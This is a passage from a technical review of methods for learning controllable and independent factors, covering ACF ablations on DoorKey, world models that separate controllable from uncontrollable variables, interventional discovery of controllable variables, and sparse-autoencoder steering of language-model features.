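In DoorKey, the door's position varies between episodes but stays fixed within each one. Its next value is the same under every action as under the no-op, so its contribution to the log-ratio is always 0. The ratio loss therefore gives no information about which latent variables should encode it. The forward loss encourages the model to encode the door's position because it helps distinguish the true next code from codes of other episodes, but any mixture of latent variables can encode it. In the 2025 results, ACF did not identify the door's vertical position.

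DMS partly recovered the door because it also penalizes the arrows from past factors. The door's position depends only on its own past, so giving it a separate latent variable takes fewer arrows than mixing it with the agent's position. DMS recovered the door to this extent even though its diagonal over all the factors was much lower.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues argue that the door's position need not be separated, since the agent only has to perceive it to open the door. This is reasonable for an agent with one task, but it narrows the claim. ACF aims to recover the factors that the agent can change in one step, and its scores on DoorKey average over some factors that the agent cannot change.

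### How much the ratio loss contributes

An ablation on DoorKey removed one loss at a time to test which parts of ACF matter. It also included a variant called Factored Markov, which combines the forward and inverse losses with ACF's separate energies. The table uses the uncorrected scores from 2025, and its last column shows the average of the largest stray values.

| Version | Diagonal | Off the diagonal |
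|---|---|---|
| Full ACF | 0.565 ± 0.042 | 0.250 ± 0.021 |
| Without inverse loss | 0.529 ± 0.027 | 0.192 ± 0.028 |
| Without ratio loss | 0.508 ± 0.077 | 0.235 ± 0.035 |
| Factored Markov | 0.486 ± 0.049 | 0.264 ± 0.034 |
| Without policy loss | 0.463 ± 0.069 | 0.230 ± 0.054 |
| Without forward loss | 0.199 ± 0.059 | 0.103 ± 0.034 |

Removing the ratio loss, which is central to the method, lowered the diagonal by 0.057, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with five seeds. The difference is about 1.4 times its standard error if the ± values are standard deviations, as the 2025 version labels them, and about 1.8 times if they are 95% confidence intervals, as the 2026 version labels the same numbers. Both ratios are below the usual threshold of about 2. The full method also had slightly more mixing off the diagonal than the version without the ratio loss.

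Most of the improvement over MSA seems to come from giving each latent variable its own energy. In *Disentangling Independently Controllable Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, a short account of the same method, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) report a diagonal of 0.169 for MSA on DoorKey by the same measure. Factored Markov reaches 0.486, four fifths of the way from MSA to full ACF.

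This is consistent with the inverse loss already determining the ratio. When each latent variable has its own energy, the inverse loss rewards the model for explaining each action as a sum of separate changes, and the ratio loss encourages nearly the same thing. Removing either one therefore does little harm as long as the other remains. The researchers did not test a version with both losses removed.

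Removing the forward loss, by contrast, lowered the score by 0.366. The inverse loss only requires the code to distinguish one action from another, and a code can do this without recording the door or much else that stays the same. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) found the reverse dependence in another method, whose forward loss penalises only the error in predicting the next code. Without the inverse loss, that method's encoder gave every image the same code, which makes prediction trivial. ACF's forward loss prevents this by itself, because the true code can't be picked out of a batch of identical ones.

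The ablation covers only DoorKey, where the agent can't control some of the factors. FourRooms might show a larger effect, since ACF's lead over the other methods was largest there, but without an ablation there we can't tell whether the lead comes from the ratio loss, the energies or both.

### Other baselines

ACF assumes that the effect of an action is visible in the next image. If the effect appears several steps later, the action at first looks the same as the no-op. The experiments used only discrete actions, and the researchers leave continuous control to future work because the effects of continuous actions are often delayed.

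*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) measures effects over 12 steps and compares each action with the average over all actions instead of a no-op. From one starting state, a simulator runs one future for each possible first action, with the same random events and later actions in each. The model learns how each outcome differs from the average, so anything that happens regardless of the first action cancels out before training.

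For the square that drifts upwards, the four pushes move it in one step by (1, 1), (−1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The average is (0, 1), and subtracting it from the result of a push to the right leaves (1, 0), the same as subtracting the result of the no-op. This works because the four pushes cancel out. If the agent could push only right or up, the average would be (0.5, 1.5), and the effect of pushing right would be (0.5, −0.5), which involves both coordinates. This isn't a problem for Chen and colleagues, who want to rank actions, not separate factors. Subtracting the same average from every action leaves the differences between actions unchanged. On four simulated control tasks with 64 added variables that the agent could not influence, their model ranked actions better than models that predict the whole future. It used numerical states instead of images, and training it requires a simulator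 that can replay the same moment several times.

In *IADD-TR*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) keep the no-op and use it to split each step into two stages, the immediate effect of the action and the natural evolution that follows. Without a further constraint, a change could be divided between the stages in many ways. Their model therefore leaves the state unchanged in the first stage whenever the action is zero, so it must learn the natural evolution from those steps. They prove that this determines the part of the intermediate state that corresponds to the observed variables. The data determine the model's hidden variables only up to an invertible transformation of the whole group, so these may stay mixed together. On five simulated robot tasks, the method was competitive with others and needed less data, but it too started from numerical states.

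Konidaris, one of ACF's inventors, has since worked on a problem that needs separated features from images. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) train agents to find goals that involve only a few features of a scene, such as the position of a key, regardless of the rest of the image. They cite ACF's paper to support the point that representations learned end to end are entangled, which makes it hard to change one factor at a time. However, they took their features from a standard outline-detection algorithm and a pretrained image segmentation model, not from ACF. They tested the agents on two grid worlds and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their method accepts separated features from any source, so a learned factorisation could replace these tools if it worked reliably on such images.

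## Factors an agent cannot move, and action data that mislead

Comparing an action with doing nothing gives no information about factors the action does not affect, such as DoorKey's door or an obstacle that moves by itself. These factors can still matter, since an agent that ignores an obstacle may run into it. A recorded action can also coincide with a change it did not cause, and a learner may then treat the change as something the agent controls.

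### A second network for the obstacles

Suppose the grid contains the agent's square at (x, y) and an obstacle at (p, q) that moves one pixel in a random direction at every step. In the code (x, y, p, q), a push to the right changes x by 1, but the obstacle's step also changes p or q by 1, so the selectivity of x is 0.5. If the code leaves out the obstacle, the selectivity of x rises to 1. The selectivity term thus rewards the encoder for leaving out the obstacle, while the reconstruction term rewards it for including the obstacle. In Sawada's reimplementation of the model by Thomas and co-authors, the code did not represent the obstacles, and the decoder redrew only the agent's square.

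Sawada's solution was to add a second encoder and decoder. The controllable pair $(f_c, g_c)$ and the uncontrollable pair $(f_u, g_u)$ each draw an image, and training minimises the error of the sum:

$$\lVert o - [\,g_c(f_c(o)) + g_u(f_u(o))\,] \rVert^2.$$

The selectivity term covers only $f_c$, so $f_u$ can record p and q without lowering it.

However, the sum does not determine which pair draws which object. In one of Sawada's two test environments, no variable of $f_c$ followed the square's vertical position closely, and no policy learned to push it down. In the other, the variables followed the right coordinates, but the uncontrollable pair drew the square along with the obstacles. Sawada therefore first trained the original model, which ignores obstacles, and initialized the controllable pair with its weights. Each pair then drew its own objects, and the correlations between $f_c$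 and the square's coordinates stayed within 0.03 of the original model's.

This separates the square from the obstacles but not p from q. The only requirement on $f_u$ is reconstruction, which allows any one-to-one relabelling of the obstacle's positions. Sawada found the variables of $f_u$ nearly independent, using a test that detects only linear dependence, and said it was unclear whether the method would work in other environments.

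### Giving the action to only part of the code

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, so an agent can try out actions in it before taking them. Several world models keep controllable and uncontrollable information in separate groups of latent variables. They differ in which groups receive the action as input.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, use the example of someone who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, describes a task by its states, actions and rewards.) The person controls the curtain, which affects the amount of sunlight. Opening it also scares away a bird, which doesn't affect the sunlight. The weather affects the sunlight but is outside the person's control, and a distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant. The model has three groups of latent variables, which we can call $c$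 for the curtain, $w$ for the weather and $b$ for the bird:

$$c_t \sim p(c_t \mid c_{t-1}, a), \qquad w_t \sim p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}), \qquad b_t \sim p(b_t \mid b_{t-1}, c_t, w_t, a).$$

The action affects $c$ and $b$ but not $w$. The reward is the sum of a term that depends on $c$ and a term that depends on $w$. The agent cannot influence the second term, so the best action depends only on $c$, and the policy receives only $c$.

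The group $c$ can include things the agent cannot change. Wang and colleagues point out that a sailor can't ignore the wind, although no action changes it. The wind affects how the boat moves, and the equation for $c$ has no input from $w$, so the wind has to be part of $c$.

This structure can also fit the same data in many ways, and in the extreme case $c$ contains everything. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise the information that $c$ carries about the observations by giving the KL divergence for $c$ a larger weight than those for $w$ and $b$. β-VAE applies the same kind of penalty to the whole code, but here it pushes information out of $c$ and into $w$ and $b$. They report better policies than earlier methods on noisy versions of simulated control tasks. According to the project page for *Denoised MDPs*, their method identified all the noise factors in a simulated robot workspace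 called RoboDesk, while an earlier method that separates information by its relation to reward removed none.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four categories to a large pretrained world model. The model's frozen encoder turns each frame into a representation, and four new networks re-encode this into four groups of latent variables. Two of the networks also receive the previous action. A reward predictor takes one group from these two networks and one from the other two. The researchers then fine-tune the world model to predict the new latent variables.

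Jha and colleagues scored planning on a scale where random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1. On ten tasks from the training data, the average rose from 0.175 to 0.199. The same amount of fine-tuning without the four groups gave 0.167, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. On six altered versions of these tasks, the average rose from 0.246 to 0.307. The gains came from tasks with a changed background or object, and scores fell on all three tasks with a changed maze. In four new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random actions. They ran 20 episodes per task and did no significance tests.

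These results do not show that the code separates controllable from uncontrollable factors. All four networks receive the whole frame, which already shows the result of the action, so an "uncontrollable" group could also encode the agent's position. Jha and colleagues did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions. They did test the division by reward, changing only the background of a scene. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the code was in the groups that the reward predictor does not receive, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original representation.

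*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) adds a penalty against this kind of leak. It divides the 192 latent variables of a JEPA into 128 controllable and 64 uncontrollable ones. One predictor uses the action to predict the controllable variables, and another predicts the uncontrollable ones without it. An inverse loss like ACF's applies only to the controllable variables. A further network is trained to recover the action from the uncontrollable variables, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. Planning uses only the controllable variables.

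The table gives planning success on four simulated tasks, with and without two coloured rectangles added to the images as distractors. LeWM is the JEPA that the other two models build on. The next column shows results for the model from *Sensorimotor World Models*, which applies an inverse loss to the whole code.

| Task | Distractors | LeWM | Inverse loss on the whole code | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
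| Reacher | None | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Reacher | Two | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT | None | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| PushT | Two | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cube | None | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Cube | Two | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TwoRoom | None | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| TwoRoom | Two | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With two distractors, the inverse loss alone was enough on three of the four tasks, and dividing the code helped only on Reacher. The division mattered more as the number of distractors grew. Success on PushT eventually fell to 0.27 without the division and 0.57 with it, and success on TwoRoom fell to 0.46 without it and 0.82 with it. Without distractors, CF-JEPA did worse than LeWM on Reacher and PushT. Byrd and colleagues took the other models' scores for that condition from the original papers, so small differences between those scores and CF-JEPA's mean little.

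### When the world and the agent move the same object

Dividing the variables into groups does not separate causes that act on the same variable. If the square drifts upwards, its vertical position changes both on its own and when the agent pushes it.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DWM* (for Decomposed World Model), split the change instead of the variables. They define the world effect as the expected change in the code if the agent does nothing:

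$$\Delta^{\text{world}}_t = \mathbb{E}[h_{t+1} \mid \text{history},\, a_t = 0] - h_t.$$

The action effect is the rest of the actual change. This resembles ACF's comparison with a no-op, except that ACF divides probabilities instead of subtracting predicted codes.

During training, DWM adds an extra output, the world head, to an existing world model. Training pushes the world head to keep its prediction the same when the action is replaced with one from another situation, and to make different predictions for different situations. Another penalty pushes the world head's prediction and the remainder of the full prediction towards a right angle. DWM discards the world head after training, so planning works as before.

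Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding gravity or a constant drift to three standard tasks. LeWM's planning success fell from 94% to 32% on PushT, from 82% to 60% on Reacher and from 94% to 60% on TwoRoom. DWM recovered part of the loss, succeeding 44%, 70.7% and 76.7% of the time on the same tasks. Training LeWM on PushT data in which the agent did nothing in 30% of the frames did not help, and its success rate was 30%. They conclude that the problem was the training objective, not a lack of examples.

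DWM's objective does not quite match its definition of the world effect. No term compares the world head's prediction with what happens when the agent does nothing, so a head that predicted the average outcome over all actions would also meet the invariance requirement. The right-angle penalty can also penalize the code (x, y), which is disentangled. For a drifting square at (3, 5), the position without a push would be (3, 6), and a push to the right adds (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between these vectors is 0.45, so the penalty is not zero. DWM improves planning, but it does not aim to give each factor its own variable.

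Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, subtract the average over actions on purpose. If $\Delta(h, a)$ is the predicted change in the code, they compute

$$u(h, a) = \Delta(h, a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} \Delta(h, a'),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. Any part of the prediction that is the same for every action cancels exactly. Unlike *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, which subtracts an average before training, this method can be applied to the output of a model that is already trained.

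In one test, Li and colleagues added moving noise cells to a grid world. With 30 such cells, the average distance between a model's predictions for different actions fell from about 1.28 to 0.002, for every architecture they trained. The predictions still contained a tiny effect of the action. A linear probe recovered the agent's movement from the centred change with an $R^2$ of 0.73, compared with 0.00 for a version of the model without the subtraction. Selecting models by prediction error, as in ordinary validation, can miss this problem. On the Atari game *Freeway*, it picked models that ignored the action in 17 of 36 runs.

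The subtraction also worked on two existing types of world model, trained on control tasks with video backgrounds. The probe recovered almost nothing about the effect of actions from the raw predicted changes, but reached an $R^2$ of 0.19 to 0.52 after centring. Better information about the effect of actions did not always improve planning. In the grid world, the new architecture reached its goals about 92% of the time, compared with 57% for a standard predictor. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to the separate streams for passive changes and action effects, rather than to the subtraction. They found no such gain on continuous control tasks.

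When the distractors moved with the agent's actions, the probe's score fell to 0 and every model reached its goals only 55% to 57% of the time. Distractors that move this way differ between actions, so the subtraction does not remove them.

### Changes that coincide with an action

In most of these tests, the distractors moved independently of the agent's actions by design. In real recordings, distractors can be correlated with the agent's actions even when the agent doesn't control them. Suppose a hidden timer has two equally likely settings. In one, a cloud in the background moves right, and the agent pushes right 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. In the other, the cloud stays still, and the agent pushes right only 10% of the time. In the recordings, the cloud moves after 90% of the pushes and 10% of the no-ops, so it looks nine times as likely to move after a push. ACF's log-ratio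 would include the cloud as if the agent controlled it. If the agent chose its actions by coin flip, the cloud would move half the time after either action, and the ratio would be 1.

The same can happen when a policy reacts to something that the learner's current image does not show. An agent that has watched an obstacle approach may push its square upwards to avoid it. A learner that sees only one image at a time cannot tell which way the obstacle is moving, so the upward push appears to bring the obstacle closer.

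Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, construct an example in which the wrong variable looks more controllable than the right one. A hidden variable $C$ drives both the action $a$ and a distractor $d$, and the action drives the state $s'$:

$$a = C + \xi, \qquad d = C + \varepsilon, \qquad s' = \beta a + \eta.$$

Suppose $C$ has variance 1, $\beta = 1$, and the noise terms $\xi$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ have standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The mutual information between the action and the distractor is then 0.51 nats, compared with 0.14 nats between the action and the state. A learner that ranks variables by their mutual information with the action would rank the distractor above the state.

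### Randomising the actions

Their method, Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), lets the agent act at random for a while, which cuts the link between $C$ and the action. It works as follows:

1. Collect 80 trajectories of 200 steps with a simple probe policy, and another 80 in which each action is drawn uniformly at random.
2. For every observed variable, measure how much it changes on average over 1, 5 and 10 steps in each trajectory.
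3. Test whether these averages differ between the two sets of trajectories.
4. Correct for the number of tests, so that on average at most 5% of the selected variables are false discoveries, and keep the variables that pass.
5. Train the agent on these variables only.

A variable that the agent cannot influence changes in the same way whichever policy the agent follows, even if it was correlated with the actions beforehand. It therefore passes the test only by chance.

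Liu and colleagues tested IBD in 12 settings, made by adding 6, 50 or 100 distractors to six simulated control tasks with 5 to 24 true variables. In 11 of the settings, an agent trained on the variables IBD selected earned about as much reward as one trained on exactly the true variables. On a version of Reacher with 50 distractors, it earned 929, compared with 925 for the true variables and 12 for all the variables. On the same task, an inverse-dynamics method, which ranks variables by how much they help to recover the action, included two distractors among the six variables it selected, and an agent trained on those six earned 28.

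Filtering does not always help. In Walker, which has 24 true variables, with 50 distractors added, the agent did better using all the variables (902) than using IBD's selection (792).

The distractors in those settings imitated the true variables but had no common cause with the actions. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues added a hidden confounder and varied whether it affected the actions, 12 distractors or both. The table gives the F1 score for selecting the controllable variables, which combines the share of selected variables that are controllable with the share of controllable variables that were selected.

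| Method | No effect | Actions only | Distractors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.733 |
| Mutual information | 0.919 | 0.724 | 0.919 | 0.403 |

Mutual information fails most clearly when the confounder affects both, selecting 8.5 of the 12 false variables on average. Inverse dynamics is more robust but still selects 3.4. This weakness matters for ACF and CF-JEPA because their inverse losses also learn from recorded actions.

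IBD selects among variables that already exist, such as joint angles, and does not learn factors from images. If an encoder produced x + y and x − y, both would pass, because pushes change both. A mixture of the square's position and the obstacle's position, such as x + p, would also pass. Liu and colleagues found that IBD detects a variable even when actions account for only about 5% of its variation. That sensitivity helps find weak effects, but a learned variable with only a small controllable part would also count as controllable. They suggest applying the test to learned features, where this problem would arise.

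### Partly random actions

Replacing every action with a random one is not always possible, for instance when several agents have to cooperate. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, study recordings in which the agents' hidden intentions coordinate their actions. A car's world model might learn that the car should accelerate when its neighbour does, although the reason is a green light. The researchers therefore let each agent follow its usual policy most of the time and take a random action with probability $\sigma$.

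As $\sigma$ increased, the models predicted the results of unfamiliar policies more accurately, and the error fell by up to two orders of magnitude on a navigation task. Collecting more demonstrations at the same $\sigma$ made little difference. Very high values of $\sigma$ could worsen predictions in altered environments.

Ghosh and colleagues' error bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N\sigma^n}$ for $N$ samples and $n$ agents, so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows as $\sigma^{-n}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, reaching the same accuracy takes 100 times as many samples for four agents as for two. They proved the bound only for environments with a finite number of states.

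### Effects that random actions rarely produce

Random actions remove confounding, but they may never change a factor that requires a long sequence of actions. If a light switch is ten squares to the right, the chance that ten random moves all go right is $4^{-10}$, or about one in a million. A longer random walk may reach the switch, but the recordings will contain few examples of the switch changing. Opening a locked door is harder still, since the agent must first find the key.

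The comparison must also span enough time. IBD compares values up to ten steps apart because a chain of $k$ causes may have no visible effect until $k$ steps have passed. Ghosh and colleagues tested a door that opens three steps after an agent toggles it. Their causal discovery method found none of the delayed mechanism when it looked back fewer than three steps, and about 60% of it with three or more.

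An agent could learn more from each trial by choosing its actions. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) study this in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, using pictures of a chain of seven variables: a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a light. In still images, neighbouring variables are correlated, but seven causal graphs fit the independences in the data, one starting at each variable. The images therefore don't determine the direction of any of the six connections.

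If we set the second variable to a new value, the variables after it change and the pusher does not, which determines the direction of the whole chain. Ding and colleagues compared this kind of intervention with collecting more ordinary images, starting from 6,000 ordinary images and 896 interventions used to calibrate the values the model reads from images. After 1,800 to 3,600 further interventions, the method recovered the correct graph in all three runs. Adding the same number of ordinary images instead left all six connections undirected.

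They also tested whether the choice of intervention matters. Intervening helped, but an active rule, which chose the variable with the most undirected connections, did not improve on a fixed rule that cycled through the variables in order. The fixed rule needed 1,800 interventions in every run, while the active rule needed 3,600 in two of the three runs. In repeated tests with new samples, the active rule failed on one of the three runs. One response measured about 0.153, just over the threshold of 0.15, so the method could not settle the direction, and the rule kept choosing the same variable until the budget ran out.

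Ding and colleagues train the encoder with numerical labels for every variable, so the method discovers only the connections between variables, not the variables themselves. The graphs are also often wrong in more complex scenes. Across eight tasks, they averaged 0 errors on two and between 4 and 9 on the other six.

### What interaction costs

Learning from interaction does not take especially many images. The complete dSprites set has 737,280 still images. ACF used 150,000 transitions for each small world, and CF-JEPA used between 920,000 and 2.3 million frames per task. IBD needs 32,000 steps of random action, about a tenth of the 300,000 steps used to train the agent afterwards.

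Anyone can copy still images, but an agent has to carry out each action in the environment that the model is meant to describe. A robot that took ten actions per second would need 53 minutes for IBD's 32,000 steps and about 64 hours for 2.3 million frames. Its data would also cover only the actions available to that robot, and those actions determine which factors the learner can separate. Simulators make interaction easier, and all the control and planning experiments in this section used them.

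Extra passive data does not always make up for missing actions. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, more still images did not determine a single direction. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, more demonstrations did little to replace random actions.

Video without recorded actions is a possible compromise. A latent action model infers an action-like variable from two successive frames and uses it to predict the second frame from the first. Researchers can then use a small set of recordings with real actions to learn how the inferred variable relates to those actions. *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains why this fails when other things move in the scene. The inferred variable is the model's only information about what changed, so to predict the second frame well, it must include the movement of these distractors as well as the agent's. The paper's method reduces this effect with segmentation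 masks, which mark the relevant part of the image. The masks replace some action labels as a source of information about what to ignore.

Random actions can also be dangerous. Ghosh and colleagues advise against applying uniform random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer, and they consider reducing the amount of randomness needed a matter of safety as well as efficiency.

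## Independent features and separately steerable features in language models

Acting at random is much easier when the environment is a trained neural network, because a researcher can change its internal numbers directly and run it again. A language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, represents the text at each layer as a long list of numbers called an activation. Interpretability researchers look for concepts in this list, such as a sentence's tense or sentiment. Each number usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so the researchers need to find new coordinates and a criterion for choosing them.

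### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of latent variables $f$, called features, and its linear decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has a direction, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which the decoder adds in proportion to the feature's value. The basic version minimises

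$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

averaged over many activations, so it rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. The average of the second term is the sum of the features' separate averages. It is the same whether two features are active in the same sentences or in different ones, so it does not reward marginal independence. The loss also does not depend on what happens when someone changes a feature, so it does not reward controllability.

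Sparsity can even favour an entangled code. Suppose a network represents the square's position on the grid by adding one direction for its column and another for its row, and all 22 directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE can give each column and each row its own feature, so every image has two active features with a total activation of 2. An SAE with 121 features can instead give each position its own feature, so every image has one active feature with an activation of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. Both codes reconstruct perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, even though each of its features depends on both x and y.

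### Which assumptions make the features identifiable

Squires and Ravikumar's framework shows what an SAE would need to recover the true concepts. They rederive a classic result for a linear decoder with at most $s$ features active at once. The features are identifiable up to order and scale if every set of $2s$ decoder directions is linearly independent. Two different codes for the same activation would differ in at most $2s$ features, so the directions of those features would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

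Three directions in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, violate the condition for $s = 2$. The first and third add up to the second, so an activation along the second direction could come from one concept or from two.

The theorem allows the concepts to be statistically dependent, but it requires every combination of up to $s$ concepts to be possible, at any strength. The square violates this because it is never in two columns at once and its features never vary in strength. Linear ICA would be an alternative, but it requires independent concepts, and usually no more of them than the activation has dimensions. SAEs normally have many more features than that.

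Squires and Ravikumar note that the usual SAE model lacks the guarantee because it does not restrict the directions, though researchers can check a trained decoder afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work that retrains the language model together with the SAE to keep the directions nearly perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover, but it changes the model the researchers set out to explain.

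The sparsity level also affects how many features an SAE recovers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 128 known features and a Top-K SAE, which keeps only the $K$ largest features for each input. The SAE recovered 98.4% of the known features with $K = 20$ but only 23.4% with $K = 50$.

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures whether repeated training runs find the same features. This stability is necessary but not sufficient for identifying the true factors, as in Manring and Huang's test on stock returns.

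### Steering as an action

Steering changes a feature from $f_k$ to a chosen value and passes the edited activation to the later layers:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f).$$

This form of the edit keeps the part of $h$ that the SAE did not reconstruct, so reconstruction error alone does not change the output.

When an agent pushes the square, it changes the world, and we observe which latent variables change in response. Steering is the counterpart in the opposite direction, where a researcher changes a latent variable and observes which concepts in the output change.

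### Four concepts with controlled correlations

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that match single concepts can also be steered separately. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" was labelled active, present, positive and science.

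Two concepts were correlated by oversampling sentences in which particular values of each occurred together, mainly positive sentiment and science. The correlation ranged from 0 to 1 in the data used to train the sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed frozen.

They compared several ways of finding features:

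- ReLU, Top-K and SpADE SAEs, the last of which makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences. Their inventors proved identifiability for them under assumptions about which concepts change.
- Existing SAEs trained on large collections of ordinary text.
- Linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the concept labels.

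The SSAE theory resembles the results on pairs of images and on sparse perturbations, but the researchers paired sentences at random. When the concepts are evenly distributed, two random sentences differ in about 2.4 of the four concepts on average, so a typical pair does not isolate one concept.

### How well features matched concepts

For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", Mueller and colleagues chose the feature that correlated with it most strongly in the training data. They then averaged the chosen features' correlations on the test sentences to get the MCC. Joshi and colleagues found that picking the best match from many random variables inflates the MCC. Choosing features on separate data avoids much of this inflation.

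Supervised probes scored much higher than the SAEs until the correlation reached 0.9, after which the probes' scores dropped sharply. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs did best among the unsupervised methods. Probe and SpADE scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5, and SSAE scores did not fall even at 1. The existing SAEs, trained on ordinary text, did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences.

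On the DCI metrics, all the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness (whether a simple predictor can recover the concepts) but low on completeness. Most features therefore responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, which is why the MCC was far from perfect. A probe generally needed about ten features before its accuracy levelled off.

### Whether steering changed only the target concept

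These scores suggest that changing a concept's best feature might affect that concept only weakly but should not affect the others. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the feature to five times its maximum activation in the training data. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of each concept value.

Their selectivity score divides the size of the change in the target concept's value by the total size of the changes in the other three concepts' values. The independence score compares effects on a single concept, dividing the effect of its own feature by the total effect of the features for other concepts. Unlike Thomas and co-authors' selectivity, these ratios can exceed 1. The table shows the averages.

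| Method | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

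Steering changed the intended concept, but it also changed others. For a sentiment feature, a selectivity of 0.29 means that the eight values of the other concepts change on average by 43% as much as the target. An equal effect on every value would give a score of 0.125, so the features do have some selectivity. The score also somewhat understates it, because a shift from active to passive voice counts twice, once for each value. Some individual features were much more selective than average, with scores as high as 1.29.

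Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 had no consistent effect. Six of the twelve averages in the table rose and six fell. Correlation in the SAE's training data therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the side effects.

Mueller and colleagues also checked whether they had steered the wrong features. Dana Arad and co-authors had found that the features that detect a concept in the input mostly don't control it in the output. When Mueller and colleagues instead chose the features with the greatest estimated influence on the final-layer probe, steering had larger but slightly less selective effects.

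### Effects that add up but are not separate

Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of the features' separate effects. The sum predicted the combined effect with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE type, model and correlation they tested.

This is consistent with the poor selectivity, because two features can act without interacting and still fail to control separate concepts. In the code (x + y, x − y), raising the first variable by 2 moves the decoded square one pixel right and one pixel up. Raising the second by 2 moves it one pixel right and one pixel down. Raising both by 2 moves it two pixels right, which is the sum of the separate effects, even though each variable alone changes both x and y.

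### Why a correlation score does not predict steering

Correlation scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, while steering depends on the direction the decoder adds. Suppose an activation stores tense and sentiment on two perpendicular axes, each with variance 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.5. A feature that reads only the tense axis gets a perfect D score on uncorrelated test sentences. But if no other feature represents sentiment, the direction (1, 0.5) gives the decoder its lowest reconstruction error, so steering tense by 1 also changes sentiment by 0.5.

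This is only one possible cause of the side effects, and the weak influence of correlation suggests that it was not the main one here. The layers after the edit can also mix concepts. In either case, a high MCC or D score shows that we can read a concept from a feature, but we need an intervention to test whether we can change that concept without changing others.

The study was small, covering four categorical concepts, artificial sentences and two modest models. It measured effects with probes, not by judging generated text. Mueller and colleagues see it as a way to find out when and why steering fails, not how often it fails in practice.

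### Side effects in larger tests

Steering also had side effects in a study without a controlled set of concepts. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 SAE features in each of four models and measured how consistent each feature's effect was across texts and how many other features changed in a later layer. Statistics computed before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to others, partly predicted both. In GPT-2-small, the features predicted to steer cleanly had more consistent effects and changed fewer other features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the only improvement was that they changed fewer other features, and in Pythia-70M only their consistency was clearly better. The best predictors differed between models.

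*Look Before You Steer* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. Steering a feature whose direction has many close neighbours also activates those neighbours. If those neighbours share the target behaviour, weaker steering is enough.

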